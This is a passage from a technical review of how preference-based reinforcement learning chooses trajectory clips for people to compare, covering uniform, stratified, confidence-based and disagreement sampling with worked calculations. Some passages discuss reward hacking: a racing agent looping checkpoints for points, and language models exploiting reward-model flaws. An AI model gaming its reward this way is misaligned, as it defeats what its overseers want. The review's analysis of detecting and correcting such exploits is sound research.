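Adikari and colleagues compared uniform sampling with entropy selection on a simulated cheetah, using one scripted teacher that preferred fast running and another that preferred a slow, energy-saving gait. Entropy selection drew ten times as many candidate pairs as needed and kept those with the highest entropy, whose answers the reward model was least sure of. Both methods used the same number of queries and the same clip length. Entropy selection did consistently but only modestly better over five seeds (runs with different random starting conditions).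 The paper shows the gain in learning curves but doesn't quantify it. Adikari and colleagues conclude that uniform sampling recovers most of the achievable return without the extra computation.

The pool of clips was unusually favourable to uniform sampling because it was varied from the start. Before training, the agent spent 100,000 steps seeking out unfamiliar states, and every later query used clips from those steps. Neither method could show people what the trained policies were doing, so the test provides little evidence about fine distinctions late in training, where uniform sampling should be weakest. The test also covers only one task.

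Segment length made a bigger difference. Adikari and colleagues compared segments of 50 steps, 35 steps and a single step on the same task, with 300 queries per teacher and five seeds. The agents with shorter segments learned faster at first but levelled off after about 200,000 steps. Those with 50-step segments overtook them and continued to improve. From this, Adikari and colleagues argue that the amount of behaviour in each query matters much more than which segments the program chooses.

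The same number of queries can take different amounts of human work, though. Three hundred pairs of 50-step segments contain 30,000 steps of behaviour, while 300 pairs of single steps contain 600. A scripted teacher judges both instantly, but a person needs longer to watch the long clips and could hardly judge a single step at all. In a small trial, members of the research team each answered 200 queries about 50-step clips in under 30 minutes, which is less than nine seconds per answer.

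By contrast, *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) found that its offline learning methods were relatively insensitive to segment length, although it had expected longer segments to help. It suggests that walking and running are repetitive, so a short segment already contains what matters. That can't fully explain the difference from *LEMUR*, because the cheetah's stride in *LEMUR* is repetitive too. Other possible reasons are that *LEMUR*'s single-step condition was extreme and that the learning methods differ. Changing the segment length requires no new algorithm, so it is worth trying before building a selection rule.

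### When to use it and when to stop

Results on other tasks are mixed. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) finds that few methods improve on random selection for language models, whereas Lee and colleagues found that uncertainty-based rules did better on their robotics benchmark. In the driving experiment with 10,000 ready-made queries, active selection learned part of the simulated users' reward faster than uniform sampling did. *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2018) attributes the poor results of random selection to redundant queries, although choosing queries actively one at a time also did poorly on two of its tasks.

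Uniform sampling is a sound default for the first batch, and it remains reasonable as long as the pool is varied and the behaviour that matters is common in it. The second condition can be checked with a rough calculation. If a share $p$ of the pool is good, $n$ queries will contain about $np^2$ comparisons between two good clips. At least 20% of the pool therefore has to be good for 500 queries to contain 20 such comparisons. If only 5% is good, 500 queries will contain about one.

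The case for uniform sampling is also stronger when refitting an ensemble would delay training or when people's preferences may change during the project. In the simulations in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024), active selection had a smaller advantage over random queries when preferences changed more. A project can also keep some uniform queries after it adopts another rule. Merk and colleagues still pair trajectories at random for a third of their queries, which keeps them from relying entirely on their reward models' uncertainty.

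Frequent ties can be a sign that uniform sampling is finding too few clips with reward. If only 5% of clips contain any reward, about 90% of uniform pairs will contain none in either clip, and a careful judge will call them equal. Ibarz and colleagues saw a high proportion of such ties on Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. Each tie adds at least $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ to the reward model's cross-entropy loss, even if the model predicts it perfectly, so the average loss on a pool with 90% ties can't fall below about 0.62. A loss near that level may mean that the model fits its labels well but has learned very little about the task. A low tie rate doesn't guarantee that the labels are informative, because people may guess when two clips look alike. Ni and colleagues warn that clips with little movement can lead to incorrect labels.

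Another sign is that no clip shows a success. One batch of 20 pairs is too small to establish this, because even if 5% of the trajectories in the pool are successes, the batch will contain none about one time in eight. If 100 queries, or 200 clips, still contain no success, the share in the pool is probably below 1.5%. The next step is to search the pool for successes, using any available task-completion signal or watching some whole trajectories. If the search finds a few, a different sampling rule can select them to show people. If there are none, the project needs more exploration or some demonstrations before it spends more of its budget.

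## Stratified sampling by estimated reward

When good behaviour is rare in the pool, uniform sampling may show people none of it. Stratified sampling divides the pool into groups, called strata, and draws a set number of trajectories from each. Ideally the strata would be based on the true return, but that is unknown before people have judged the behaviour, so the usual substitute is the return that the current reward model predicts.

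### Scoring, cutting and allotting

The program runs the reward model over every trajectory in the pool, adds up each trajectory's predicted rewards and sorts the trajectories by their totals. It then cuts the sorted list into strata and draws at random within each one, so nobody has to spend time on the selection.

The totals can mislead if trajectories differ in length. When people compare segments of equal length, adding the same amount to the reward at every step changes none of the predicted answers, so the labels can't determine that amount. Suppose one attempt ends in a fall after 50 steps, with an average predicted reward of 0.5 per step, and another lasts 1,000 steps with an average of 0.1. The totals are 25 and 100. If we subtract 0.2 from every step, the model fits its labels equally well, but the totals become 15 and −100, which reverses their order. Sorting by the average reward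 per step avoids this.

The designer also has to decide where to cut. The table shows three ways to divide the same twelve trajectories by predicted return.

| Method | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-sized groups (quantiles) | 2, 3, 3, 4 | 5, 6, 7, 8 | 20, 22, 24, 60 |
| Bands of equal width | 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 20 | 22, 24 | 60 |
| Clusters (k-means) | 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 | 20, 22, 24 | 60 |

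K-means is a standard clustering algorithm that looks for a chosen number of centres and assigns each value to the nearest one, to minimise the total squared distance between the values and their centres.

Quantiles depend only on the order of the trajectories. The other two methods also depend on the size of the gaps in estimated reward, which comparison labels determine poorly when the gaps are large. However, quantiles can group an exceptional trajectory with ordinary ones, as happens to the 60 in the first row. With fixed limits, almost every trajectory falls into the lowest band early in training. Kharyal and colleagues had a similar problem with the categories their simulated teacher used for rating clips. On the walking task, they split returns below 100 into eight categories for the first 40 ratings and later merged these into three.

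Drawing from each stratum in proportion to its size gives the same average mix of strata as uniform sampling, without the variation from batch to batch. Drawing the same number from every stratum favours the small ones. *ToolRM* (2025), which trains reward models for language models that use tools, does roughly the latter, but with pairs of responses. It groups candidate pairs by data source and by strength of preference, in ten bands of equal width. It takes everything from the smallest group and spreads the rest of the quota as evenly as possible over the others. With groups of 5, 40 and 400 pairs and a quota of 90, this gives 5, 40 and 45, while uniform sampling would give about 1, 8 and 81. When draws aren't proportional to stratum size, the labels no longer represent the pool, so error estimates based on them need reweighting.

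*Chasing the Tail* (2025) gives a reason to sample more than a proportional share from the top stratum. It argues that language models learn to exploit flaws in their reward models mainly because of errors about the best responses. Under the usual penalty for moving away from the starting policy, the ideal policy multiplies each response's starting probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$, where $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty, and then rescales the results to add up to 1. If rewards range evenly from 0 to 1 and $\beta$ is 0.1, the best tenth of the responses gets 63% of the probability and the worst half gets 0.7%, so errors about the worst half hardly matter. *Chasing the Tail* concludes that a reward model can guide training well if it ranks the high-quality responses accurately. This is different for an untrained robot, whose starting policy may produce no good behaviour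 at all, and which first has to learn which failures are less bad.

The width of the top stratum matters as well. In the earlier pool of 80 poor, 15 middling and 5 good trajectories, a perfect ranking would put all 5 good ones in the top 30%, along with the 15 middling and 10 poor ones. Two random draws from this stratum would both be good 2.3% of the time, compared with 0.2% for the whole pool. If the top stratum held only the best 5%, both trajectories in every pair would be good. But five trajectories make only ten different pairs, so the program would soon have to cut new segments from the same trajectories.

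### Pairing within and across strata

Suppose the program has drawn four clips from the top stratum and eight from the rest, enough for six comparisons. It can pair each top clip with a lower one and pair the four remaining lower clips with each other. It can also pair clips within strata, which gives two comparisons between top clips and four between lower ones. If it pairs the clips at random, it will compare two top clips only about once every two batches, on average.

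People usually find it easier to compare trajectories from different strata. *Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) assumes that a person's answers become more accurate as the difference in value between two trajectories grows. These comparisons establish the broad ordering, but once the reward model has learned it, more of them add little. If people answer at random 10% of the time, as Christiano and colleagues assume, they will get even the most obvious comparisons wrong 5% of the time.

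Pairs from the same stratum can refine the ordering, because the reward model's predictions for them are less certain. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) bases its selection method on the idea that near-ties are informative because they are the most ambiguous pairs. However, people may not be able to label near-ties reliably. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models* (2023) takes its clips from a planner that tries many sequences of actions and narrows its search over several rounds. The method includes clips from every round because those from the last round alone might be too similar for people to label reliably.

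Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, use a formula that covers both concerns. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features. Then the Fisher information, which measures how much an answer is expected to reveal about the weights, is

$$(\phi_1 - \phi_2)(\phi_1 - \phi_2)^\top \, p(1-p),$$

where $\phi_1$ and $\phi_2$ are the features of the two clips and $p$ is the probability that the person prefers the first. The factor $p(1-p)$ is largest when the answer is a coin toss and close to zero when it is obvious. The rest of the expression grows with the difference between the clips. Shen and colleagues compare an obvious pair to a chess match between a world champion and a beginner, which reveals little about how good either player is.

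If there is only one feature, two clips can differ only in their returns. The information from comparing them is then proportional to $g^2 p(1-p)$, where $g$ is the gap in return and $p$ is the probability that people prefer the clip with the higher return. This is 0 for a gap of 0, 0.20 for a gap of 1, 0.17 for a gap of 5 and 0.04 for a gap of 7. The most informative pairs have a moderate gap of about 2.4, where the value peaks at 0.44 and people would prefer the higher-return clip 92% of the time.

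When the reward depends on several features, two clips can have the same return for different reasons. One robot might walk fast but wobble, while another walks slowly and steadily. Even if their predicted returns are equal, the person's choice between them shows how they weigh speed against steadiness. Pairs from the same stratum are therefore most useful when the clips look different, and close to useless when they are nearly identical.

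Comparisons within a stratum can't reveal that the whole stratum is overrated. As with comparisons within one stage of a task, lowering every return in the stratum by ten would change none of the predicted answers. For example, a racing agent might circle through the checkpoints to collect points and never finish the race. If such loops fill the top stratum, comparing one with another only shows which loop people dislike less. To find out that the loops are overrated, someone has to compare one with a clip of ordinary racing.

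*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) deliberately constructs comparisons of this kind. Its method learns a correction to a hand-written reward function. In each round, it trains a policy on the corrected reward, and people compare that policy's trajectories with those of a reference policy, such as a simple rule-based policy or one previously in use. If the original reward function ranked a pair wrongly, the method tends to lower the rejected trajectory's score rather than raise the other's. On benchmarks where agents exploit flawed rewards, it needed substantially fewer preferences than methods that learned a reward from scratch. The hand-written starting point and the new training objective also contributed, so the result doesn't show the effect of the pairing alone.

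### How R4 draws its clips

Kharyal and colleagues stratify trajectories by predicted return in their rating-based method, R4 (Ranked Return Regression for RL). People rate one clip at a time, so there is no pairing step. The program sorts the latest 50 trajectories by predicted return, then takes one third of its draws from the top 30% and two thirds from the remaining 70%. It cuts a 50-step clip from each chosen trajectory. Half the time it picks the clip at random, and half the time it picks the stretch with the highest predicted return.

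With twelve draws, R4 selects 4 of the 15 trajectories in the top stratum and 8 of the 35 below it. Each trajectory in the top stratum therefore has a 27% chance of selection, and each of the others has a 23% chance. An exactly proportional split would be 3.6 and 8.4, so R4 favours the top stratum only slightly.

Stratifying mainly makes the mix of high- and low-reward trajectories more consistent between batches. Three uniform draws would include nothing from the top stratum 33% of the time, while R4's rule always takes one of the three from there. The benefit is smaller in larger batches. R4 collected 10 ratings per session on most tasks and 20 on the humanoid task, and ten uniform draws would miss the top stratum less than 2% of the time. Twelve uniform draws would include between two and five trajectories from the top stratum in about 85% of sessions.

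The choice of clip favours high predictions much more strongly. In a 1,000-step episode, a random 50-step clip shares at least half its length with the highest-scoring clip about 5% of the time, compared with about 53% for a clip chosen by R4's rule. People therefore often see the part of a trajectory that the reward model rates most highly, even when the trajectory has a low total.

Kharyal and colleagues tested the sampling rule together with a dynamic feedback schedule, which collects ratings often at first and less often later. A simulated teacher provided the ratings. On two of the three tasks, R4 performed about as well without either addition. Either one alone sustained performance, and combining them improved it slightly but consistently. Kharyal and colleagues did not test the choice of trajectories separately from the choice of clips, so the small gain may not come from the strata.

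R4 reached higher final returns than all four competing methods on four of six tasks, but the sampler probably explains little of this. R4 also fits its reward model in a new way, and in offline experiments this change alone beat an earlier rating-based method that learned from the same kind of data. The new fitting procedure also balances the classes somewhat. Each training example combines one trajectory from every rating class, so a class with one trajectory has as much influence as a class with fifty. This may partly explain why balancing the clips beforehand made so little difference.

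In another test, Kharyal and colleagues gave R4's additions to the competing methods, which then performed the same or worse. But the paper is inconsistent about which additions the methods received. The main text mentions only the feedback schedule, a passage in the appendix adds the sampling rule, and a figure caption suggests that each method kept its own way of choosing queries. Three of the competing methods learn from pairwise comparisons, so this could have been a direct test of R4's sampler on pairs, but it is unclear whether those methods used it.

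### Clustering the predicted returns

R4's strata always contain 30% and 70% of the pool, whatever the predicted returns are. In *Boosting Feedback Efficiency of Interactive Reinforcement Learning by Adaptive Learning from Scores*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2023) instead group trajectories by clustering their predicted returns. To choose $k$ new trajectories, their program runs k-means with $k$ clusters and takes the trajectory nearest each centre. With $k = 3$, it would choose the trajectories with returns of 5, 22 and 60 from the twelve in the table. Three uniform draws would include the trajectory with a return of 60 only a quarter of the time.

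This works well for finding a lone success, or a lone trajectory that the model badly overrates. But each cluster gets one draw whether it contains one trajectory or eighty. The program also always takes the most central member, so trajectories near the edge of a cluster can't be selected in that round.

The teacher watches whole trajectories, mostly 300 steps long, and gives each a score from 0 to 10. At first the teacher scores 5 trajectories after every 10 episodes. Once the agent reaches about a quarter of the maximum return, this changes to 10 trajectories after every 100 episodes. The program then turns the scores into comparisons, and 300 scores are enough for 44,850 pairs. It treats close scores with caution. If two scores differ by $d$, the label for the better trajectory is

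$$1 - \frac{1}{2(d+2)^2},$$

which is 0.94 for a difference of one point and 0.995 for a difference of eight. Pairs that are far apart therefore count as nearly certain, while closer pairs still contribute but allow for a scoring mistake.

Liu and colleagues compared three ways of drawing pairs from the scored trajectories to train the reward model. The best one drew trajectories with probability proportional to the cube of their score, so a trajectory scoring 8 was eight times as likely to be drawn as one scoring 4. With simulated scoring errors, it clearly beat uniform and entropy-based drawing on a running task and a button-pressing task. This supports comparing good behaviour widely with everything else, but only among trajectories the teacher has already scored. Liu and colleagues did not compare k-means with any other way of choosing which trajectories to show, so nobody knows whether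 k-means helps.

Their full method did at least as well as PEBBLE with less than a third as many labels. The saving in human effort is smaller than the reduction in labels, because each score required watching 300 steps, whereas each PEBBLE comparison required only two 50-step clips.

Neither R4 nor the method of Liu and colleagues used pairwise preferences, so their results are limited evidence about how to choose pairs for people to compare. A rating can place a clip on the whole scale, which lets the program compare it with every other rated clip without asking a person again. With pairwise preferences, each comparison uses one of a limited number of queries, and a well-balanced set of clips can still produce uninformative pairs.

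### Evidence from pairwise comparisons

No published experiment seems to compare stratified with uniform sampling when people answer pairwise queries. The closest results concern the gap between the two items in a pair, and they are mixed.

Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, generated 200 responses to each prompt and scored them with an existing reward model. For each prompt, they chose seven responses: those with the lowest and highest scores, and those closest to the mean $\mu$, $\mu \pm \sigma$ and $\mu \pm 2\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. They built a separate dataset from each of the 21 possible pairings and used direct preference optimisation to train four language models on each dataset, producing 84 trained models.

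Widely separated pairs did best, with the combination of $\mu + 2\sigma$ and $\mu - 2\sigma$ performing best in most cases. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, this combination gave a length-adjusted win rate of 48.18% on a benchmark of 805 questions, compared with 34.63% for $\mu + 2\sigma$ and $\mu + \sigma$. Pairing the highest-reward response with the lowest-reward one produced the lowest training loss but a win rate about three points below the best combination, which Xiao and colleagues think may be a sign of overfitting.

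Lee and colleagues found something closer to the opposite in experiments with a simulated teacher. On the four-legged robot, with a budget of 2,000 queries, rules that chose uncertain pairs led to more "equally good" answers than other rules, but also to agents with higher returns. One of these rules was entropy selection, which in effect pairs clips within very narrow strata, because the reward model's predictions are least certain for clips with almost the same predicted return.

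Differences in training may explain much of the conflict. Direct preference optimisation has no separate reward model, so it trains the language model away from one response even when both are good. A reward model trained on the same pair can give both a high score, as long as it ranks them correctly. Xiao and colleagues also trained each model on only one kind of pair, so their results don't show whether adding a few close comparisons to a dataset of wide ones would help.

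Neither study used human labels, so neither includes the main disadvantage of close pairs. Until someone runs the test with people, mixing pairs from the same stratum with pairs from different strata is safer than using either kind alone.

### When the strata are wrong

Strata are least reliable at the start, when the reward model has seen few or no labels. Kharyal and colleagues acknowledge that the reward model's random initial settings affect the agent's early learning, and they collect frequent feedback at the start partly to counter this. Frequent early feedback also means that R4 does much of its sampling while its strata are still poor.

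Some reward models never learn to rank trajectories well. Kharyal and colleagues measured how closely the learned rewards agreed with the true reward in ranking the trajectories from training, on a scale from −1 (complete reversal) to 1 (perfect agreement). On three tasks, R4 scored between 0.60 and 0.72, while the earlier rating-based method scored 0.26, 0.02 and −0.01. Strata based on the earlier method's predictions would have been almost unrelated to true reward on the last two tasks.

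Random strata do little harm, since drawing from them amounts to uniform sampling. A consistently wrong ranking does more harm, particularly when the allotment is uneven. Suppose the reward model places the best behaviour in the bottom 70% of a pool of 50 trajectories. Under R4's allotment, each trajectory in that bottom 70% still has a 23% chance of selection in a session of twelve. If a designer gave ten of the twelve draws to the top stratum, that chance would fall to 6%.

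People are also more likely to correct the reward model when it overrates behaviour than when it underrates it. Overrated behaviour rises to the top stratum, where people have a better chance of seeing it and marking it down. *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions* (2021) favours promising trajectories partly for this reason, and partly because doing so teaches the reward model to distinguish high-quality behaviour from very high-quality behaviour, which makes the agent less likely to settle for mediocre results. Underrated behaviour sinks to a stratum that may get few draws. The agent also learns to avoid it, so it may disappear from a pool that holds only recent trajectories before anyone can correct the mistake.

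Even overrated behaviour stays uncorrected until people see it. If one of the 15 top trajectories contains an exploit, a session of twelve draws has a 27% chance of including that trajectory, and even then the clip may come from a part without the exploit.

Trajectories with similar returns can also look quite different to people. In R4's user study, eight participants rated clips of a robot arm, a hopping robot or both, and often gave different ratings to clips with similar true returns. Some of this may be inconsistency, but people may also notice qualities that the return doesn't measure. In a study described in *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared clips with the true return shown above each one, as a guide for unclear pairs. In some comparisons, most preferred the clip with the lower return, because a movement that scores well can still look clumsy or indirect. Even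 a stratum based on a perfect estimate of the return could therefore mix behaviour that people like with behaviour they dislike.

Drawing some trajectories uniformly makes stratified sampling less dependent on the estimated rewards. If four of twelve draws are uniform, every trajectory in a pool of 50 has at least an 8% chance of selection, however badly the model ranks it. Rescoring the pool and recutting the strata after each update to the reward model also helps. This adds little work in R4 and the method of Liu and colleagues, which already recompute the rewards of all stored experience at that point to train the agent. If the pool keeps old trajectories, the designer should also check how many labels each one has. *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions* points out that when a pool keeps growing and labels arrive at a constant rate,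 the earliest trajectories end up with more labels than later ones.

Trajectories in the same stratum can show different behaviour, so the program can cluster them by measurements such as speed and posture, and draw from each cluster. Suppose 12 of the 15 trajectories in the top stratum show a shuffle and 3 show a hop. Four random draws would miss the hop 36% of the time, while one draw from each cluster would always include it. How much this improves the trained agent is uncertain. Lee and colleagues found that choosing queries to cover the pool did no better than uniform sampling and took longer, so researchers might first watch a few clips from each stratum to see whether they differ enough to make clustering worthwhile.

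## Confidence-based selection

Confidence-based selection uses both a trajectory's predicted return and a measure of how uncertain that prediction is. Stratified sampling uses only the predicted return, so it treats two trajectories with a predicted return of 20 the same, even if people have judged dozens of clips like one of them and none like the other.

Confidence-based selection covers three techniques. Uncertainty sampling shows people the pairs whose answers the current reward model predicts with the least confidence. An upper confidence bound favours trajectories that could turn out to be very good because their predicted return is high, very uncertain, or both. Pseudo-labelling records the model's prediction as the label when its confidence is high, so no person sees the pair.

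These three methods can treat the same trajectory in opposite ways. If the reward model confidently gives a gait a high reward, an upper confidence bound will favour it. Uncertainty sampling will skip most comparisons between that gait and worse ones, and pseudo-labelling may label them automatically.

### Upper confidence bounds

The bound for a trajectory $\tau$ is

$$u(\tau) = \hat R(\tau) + \lambda\, s(\tau),$$

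where $s(\tau)$ is the standard deviation of the predicted return and $\lambda$ is a multiplier that the designer chooses. Suppose one trajectory has a predicted return of 6 with a deviation of 1, and another has a predicted return of 4 with a deviation of 3. With $\lambda = 1$, both bounds are 7. With $\lambda = 2$, the uncertain trajectory wins by 10 to 8.

*Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions* uses this rule with a reward function that makes the deviation easy to compute. The function divides all states and actions into regions and gives each region $x$ a per-step reward $r_x$ with variance $c_x$. A trajectory that spends $n_x$ steps in each region $x$ has a predicted return of $\sum_x n_x r_x$ with variance $\sum_x n_x^2 c_x$. Ten steps in a region with a per-step reward of 0.6 and a deviation of 0.1 therefore give a predicted return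 of 6 with a deviation of 1, as in the example.

The program then adds the two bounds in each eligible pair, subtracts the smallest sum from every sum, and draws pairs with probability proportional to the results. Suppose there is a third trajectory with a bound of 3, alongside the two with bounds of 8 and 10. The sums are 18, 13 and 11, which become 7, 2 and 0. The program draws the two trajectories with the highest bounds together 78% of the time and never draws the two with the lowest bounds together. It also skips pairs that people have already judged and requires at least one trajectory in each new pair to have been in an earlier comparison, so a chain of comparisons connects all the judged trajectories.

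This rule rarely selects uncertain trajectories with low predicted returns. With $\lambda = 2$, a trajectory with a predicted return of −5 and a deviation of 3 has a bound of only 1. Underrated behaviour is therefore less likely to be corrected than overrated behaviour, as with strata that favour high predicted returns. The rule also scores each trajectory separately, so it may pair two promising trajectories that look almost the same.

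The method had mixed results with people. With about 600 comparisons, or roughly an hour of work, pooled from 62 participants, agents learned to land a spacecraft and balance a pendulum almost as well as they did with a simulated teacher. On a maze and a driving task, the learned rewards were badly wrong. These tests evaluated the whole method, so they don't show how much the bound helped. In a follow-up on aircraft handling, *Reward Learning with Trees* (Bewley, Lawry and colleagues, 2022) instead compared each new trajectory with randomly chosen earlier ones and found this satisfactory, which suggests that the bound wasn't essential.

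### Letting the reward model answer

Suppose a program pseudo-labels pairs of clips with a 95% threshold. It runs the reward model on pairs that nobody has judged, and whenever the predicted probability that one clip is better exceeds 95%, it adds the pair to the training set with that clip marked as better.

Training the reward model on its own confident predictions, called pseudo-labels, adds no information about what people want. It can still help the model treat similar clips consistently, provided the predictions are right. If 95% are right, 1,000 pseudo-labels will include about 50 errors. If the model is overconfident and only 80% are right, they will include about 200 errors, which the next round of training will reinforce.

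SURF (2022), an extension of PEBBLE, combines pseudo-labelling with data augmentation, which trains the model on altered copies of clips. *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues, 2024) compared SURF with PEBBLE using a simulated teacher and ten runs per condition. Both chose queries by ensemble disagreement. Scores are the agent's return over the course of training as a fraction of the return with the true reward.

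| Task | Labels | PEBBLE | SURF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, walk | 50 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| Walker, walk | 500 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Quadruped, walk | 50 | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| Quadruped, walk | 500 | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| Cheetah, run | 50 | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| Cheetah, run | 500 | 0.86 | 0.56 |

SURF did better than PEBBLE on all three tasks with 50 labels. But on the cheetah, SURF scored about the same with 500 labels as with 50, while PEBBLE improved greatly. The machine-generated labels may have outweighed the extra human ones, but the comparison doesn't isolate their effect because SURF also uses augmentation. Across these six conditions and four with a robot arm, the average score rose from 0.46 to 0.55.

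Pseudo-labels shouldn't count towards coverage. A training set with 100 human answers and 1,000 pseudo-labels may contain a wide range of behaviour, but people have judged only a small part of it.

RUNE (2022) uses uncertainty to guide the agent rather than to choose queries. It encourages the agent to explore where the reward is uncertain, which changes the pool of trajectories to choose from. It averaged 0.46 in the same tests, no better than PEBBLE.

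### Disagreement and entropy

The other kind of confidence-based selection, which is the most common, asks people about pairs where the reward model is unsure. One measure of this uncertainty is ensemble disagreement, the spread of predictions among several reward models trained on the same judgements. To fill a batch of 20 queries, a program might draw 200 candidate pairs of clips uniformly at random. For each pair, every model in the ensemble predicts the probability that a person will prefer the first clip. The program then shows people the 20 pairs whose predictions have the highest variance.

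To make the members differ, Christiano and colleagues train each one on its own sample of the recorded answers, drawn with replacement and equal in size to the full set. Each sample leaves out about 37% of the answers, which are used to check that member for overfitting. Any two members have about 40% of the recorded answers in common.

Entropy selection starts with the same random candidates but needs only one probability $p$ for each pair. It keeps the pairs with the highest entropy,

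$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

This is 1 bit when $p = 0.5$, falls to 0.47 bits when $p = 0.9$, and reaches 0 when the prediction is certain.

The table compares the two measures on three pairs, using an ensemble of three models. The entropy is that of the average prediction.

| Pair | Predictions | Average | Entropy | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 bit | 0 |
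| B | 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 | 0.5 | 1 bit | 0.107 |
| C | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.47 bits | 0 |

Entropy ranks A and B equally, while variance selects only B. All three models predict that people are equally likely to prefer either clip in A, which might be true if the clips show two equally good gaits. Their predictions for B conflict, so the ensemble hasn't learned which clip people prefer.

The answer to B can show which model is wrong. If the person prefers the first clip, the answer adds 2.30 to the loss of the model that predicted 0.1, 0.69 for the one that predicted 0.5, and 0.11 for the one that predicted 0.9. Even an answer of "equally good" distinguishes between them, adding 1.20 to the loss of each extreme model and 0.69 to that of the middle one. Any answer to A adds 0.69 to the loss of all three. Entropy therefore doesn't distinguish a true near-tie from ignorance, but disagreement does,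 and so does information gain, the expected fall in uncertainty about the reward from hearing the answer.

The distinction is less clear in practice. Lee and colleagues compute entropy from a single model instead of an average. If that model were the one that predicted 0.1 for B, the entropy would be 0.47 bits, and B would look as settled as C. Low disagreement can also mean that the models are untrained rather than that a pair is a tie. Before training, the models may give almost no reward to anything, so they predict close to 0.5 for every pair. Every pair then looks like A, even though nobody has judged any of them. This is another reason to choose the first batch uniformly.

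### When disagreement made agents worse

Christiano and colleagues tested disagreement-based selection by removing it from their system. In one version, they kept the ensemble but chose queries at random. In another, they trained a single reward model, also with random queries. Comparing the first version with the full system shows the effect of the selection rule, and comparing the two versions shows the effect of averaging several models. These effects need to be separated because an ensemble can give better rewards even when its disagreement isn't used to choose queries.

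They ran these versions on eight simulated robotics tasks, with 700 labels and five runs each, and on seven Atari games, with 5,500 labels and generally three runs each. A simulated teacher supplied the labels. Selecting by disagreement made performance worse on some tasks. The paper reports learning curves for each task but no final scores. With so few runs, some of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

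Christiano and colleagues call the selection rule a crude approximation. It is crude partly because they used only three models. If predictions from differently trained models follow a bell curve, a variance estimated from three of them has a standard error as large as the true variance. Nine models would halve that error but take three times as much training. When only pairs with scores in the top tenth are kept, this noise means that many are selected by chance.

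Noise alone would only make the selection more like random sampling. Disagreement can do worse than random only if high-scoring pairs tend to be less useful than average. Hu and colleagues' explanation is that these pairs often show behaviour the agent has abandoned. That applies less well here, because Christiano and colleagues drew clips from the agent's trajectories as training went on. Unusual clips and repeated questions are other possible causes.

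The runs with human labels don't show whether choosing queries by disagreement helps, because Christiano and colleagues made only one such run per task and tested random queries only with the simulated teacher.

### Six sampling rules on a four-legged robot

Lee and colleagues found a clearer advantage for uncertainty sampling in 2021. They trained PEBBLE to make a four-legged robot walk, using simulated teachers and six ways to choose queries:

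- uniform sampling
- ensemble disagreement, with three reward models
- entropy
- coverage, which chooses pairs so that no candidate is far from a chosen one (k-centre selection)
- disagreement followed by coverage
- entropy followed by coverage

The last two rules keep a larger set of uncertain pairs and then choose pairs from it for coverage. The total budget was either 2,000 queries in sessions of 200 or 1,000 queries in sessions of 100. Lee and colleagues ran each rule ten times and averaged the middle half of the results so that one exceptional run couldn't skew the comparison.

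Disagreement and entropy, each used alone, outperformed the other four rules. Coverage sampling may have failed to beat uniform sampling because it measured distance between the raw states in the clips. Two clips of the same gait can be far apart on this measure if one starts half a stride later, even though a person would see no meaningful difference.

Uncertainty sampling won despite producing more ties. Lee and colleagues counted ties with a teacher that calls two clips equal if their returns differ by less than 10% of the current policy's average return over a clip of that length. For example, a policy that earns 500 over a 1,000-step episode earns about 25 over a 50-step clip, so a gap below 2.5 is a tie. Lee and colleagues suggest that uncertain queries give the reward model more information, and pair B shows how this can be true even when the answer is a tie.

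Their results also suggest that ties are useful. On the same robot, with queries chosen by disagreement, agents did better when the teacher could declare a tie than when it always named a winner. If a teacher has to choose between two nearly identical clips, the reward model is trained on that choice as if it were a real preference. A project that uses uncertainty sampling should therefore let people answer "equally good". Christiano and colleagues also found ties informative, as long as they weren't too common.

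The comparison covers only one task, and every rule chose from a pool that was already varied because of exploration before training. In Lee and colleagues' wider benchmark, where all methods selected pairs by disagreement, performance often suffered when teachers gave wrong answers. One of those teachers sampled its answers from Bradley-Terry probabilities, so it erred most often on close pairs, which uncertainty sampling tends to select.

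### What the labels end up containing

Uncertainty sampling considerably changes the mix of pairs that people label. Suppose the ensemble disagrees strongly about 5% of the pairs in the pool. A batch of 20 pairs drawn uniformly contains one such pair on average. If uncertainty sampling chooses the batch from 200 candidates, about ten of them are such pairs and all ten are selected, so their share rises from 5% to about 50%.

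Most of these pairs lie close to the boundary where the predicted preference switches from one clip to the other. Entropy selects such pairs by design, and disagreement largely does too. Suppose three models predict that one clip's return exceeds another's by 6, 8 and 12. All three give that clip a probability above 99.7% of being preferred, and the variance of these probabilities is about one in a million. If the predicted gaps are instead −1, 0 and 1, the variance is 0.036. The program will therefore ask people about pairs where the models disagree about which clip is better, but almost never about pairs where they disagree only about how much better it is.

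How much an uncertain comparison helps depends on which behaviours it compares. If the agent is choosing between two gaits, labels that compare them are useful, but labels that compare two ways of falling over are of little use once the agent has abandoned both. Uncertain comparisons can also come from many unrelated parts of the pool, so a diverse batch may still include little good behaviour.

### Odd clips and repeated questions

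The models disagree about some clips because the clips are strange, such as one where a robot is wedged upside down against a wall or a game character is already dead at the start. The models have few labels for similar clips, so their predictions vary. If 2% of pairs contain such clips, a batch of 20 pairs chosen uniformly at random will include 0.4 of them on average. Choosing the 20 pairs with the most disagreement from 200 candidates could include four, a fifth of the batch.

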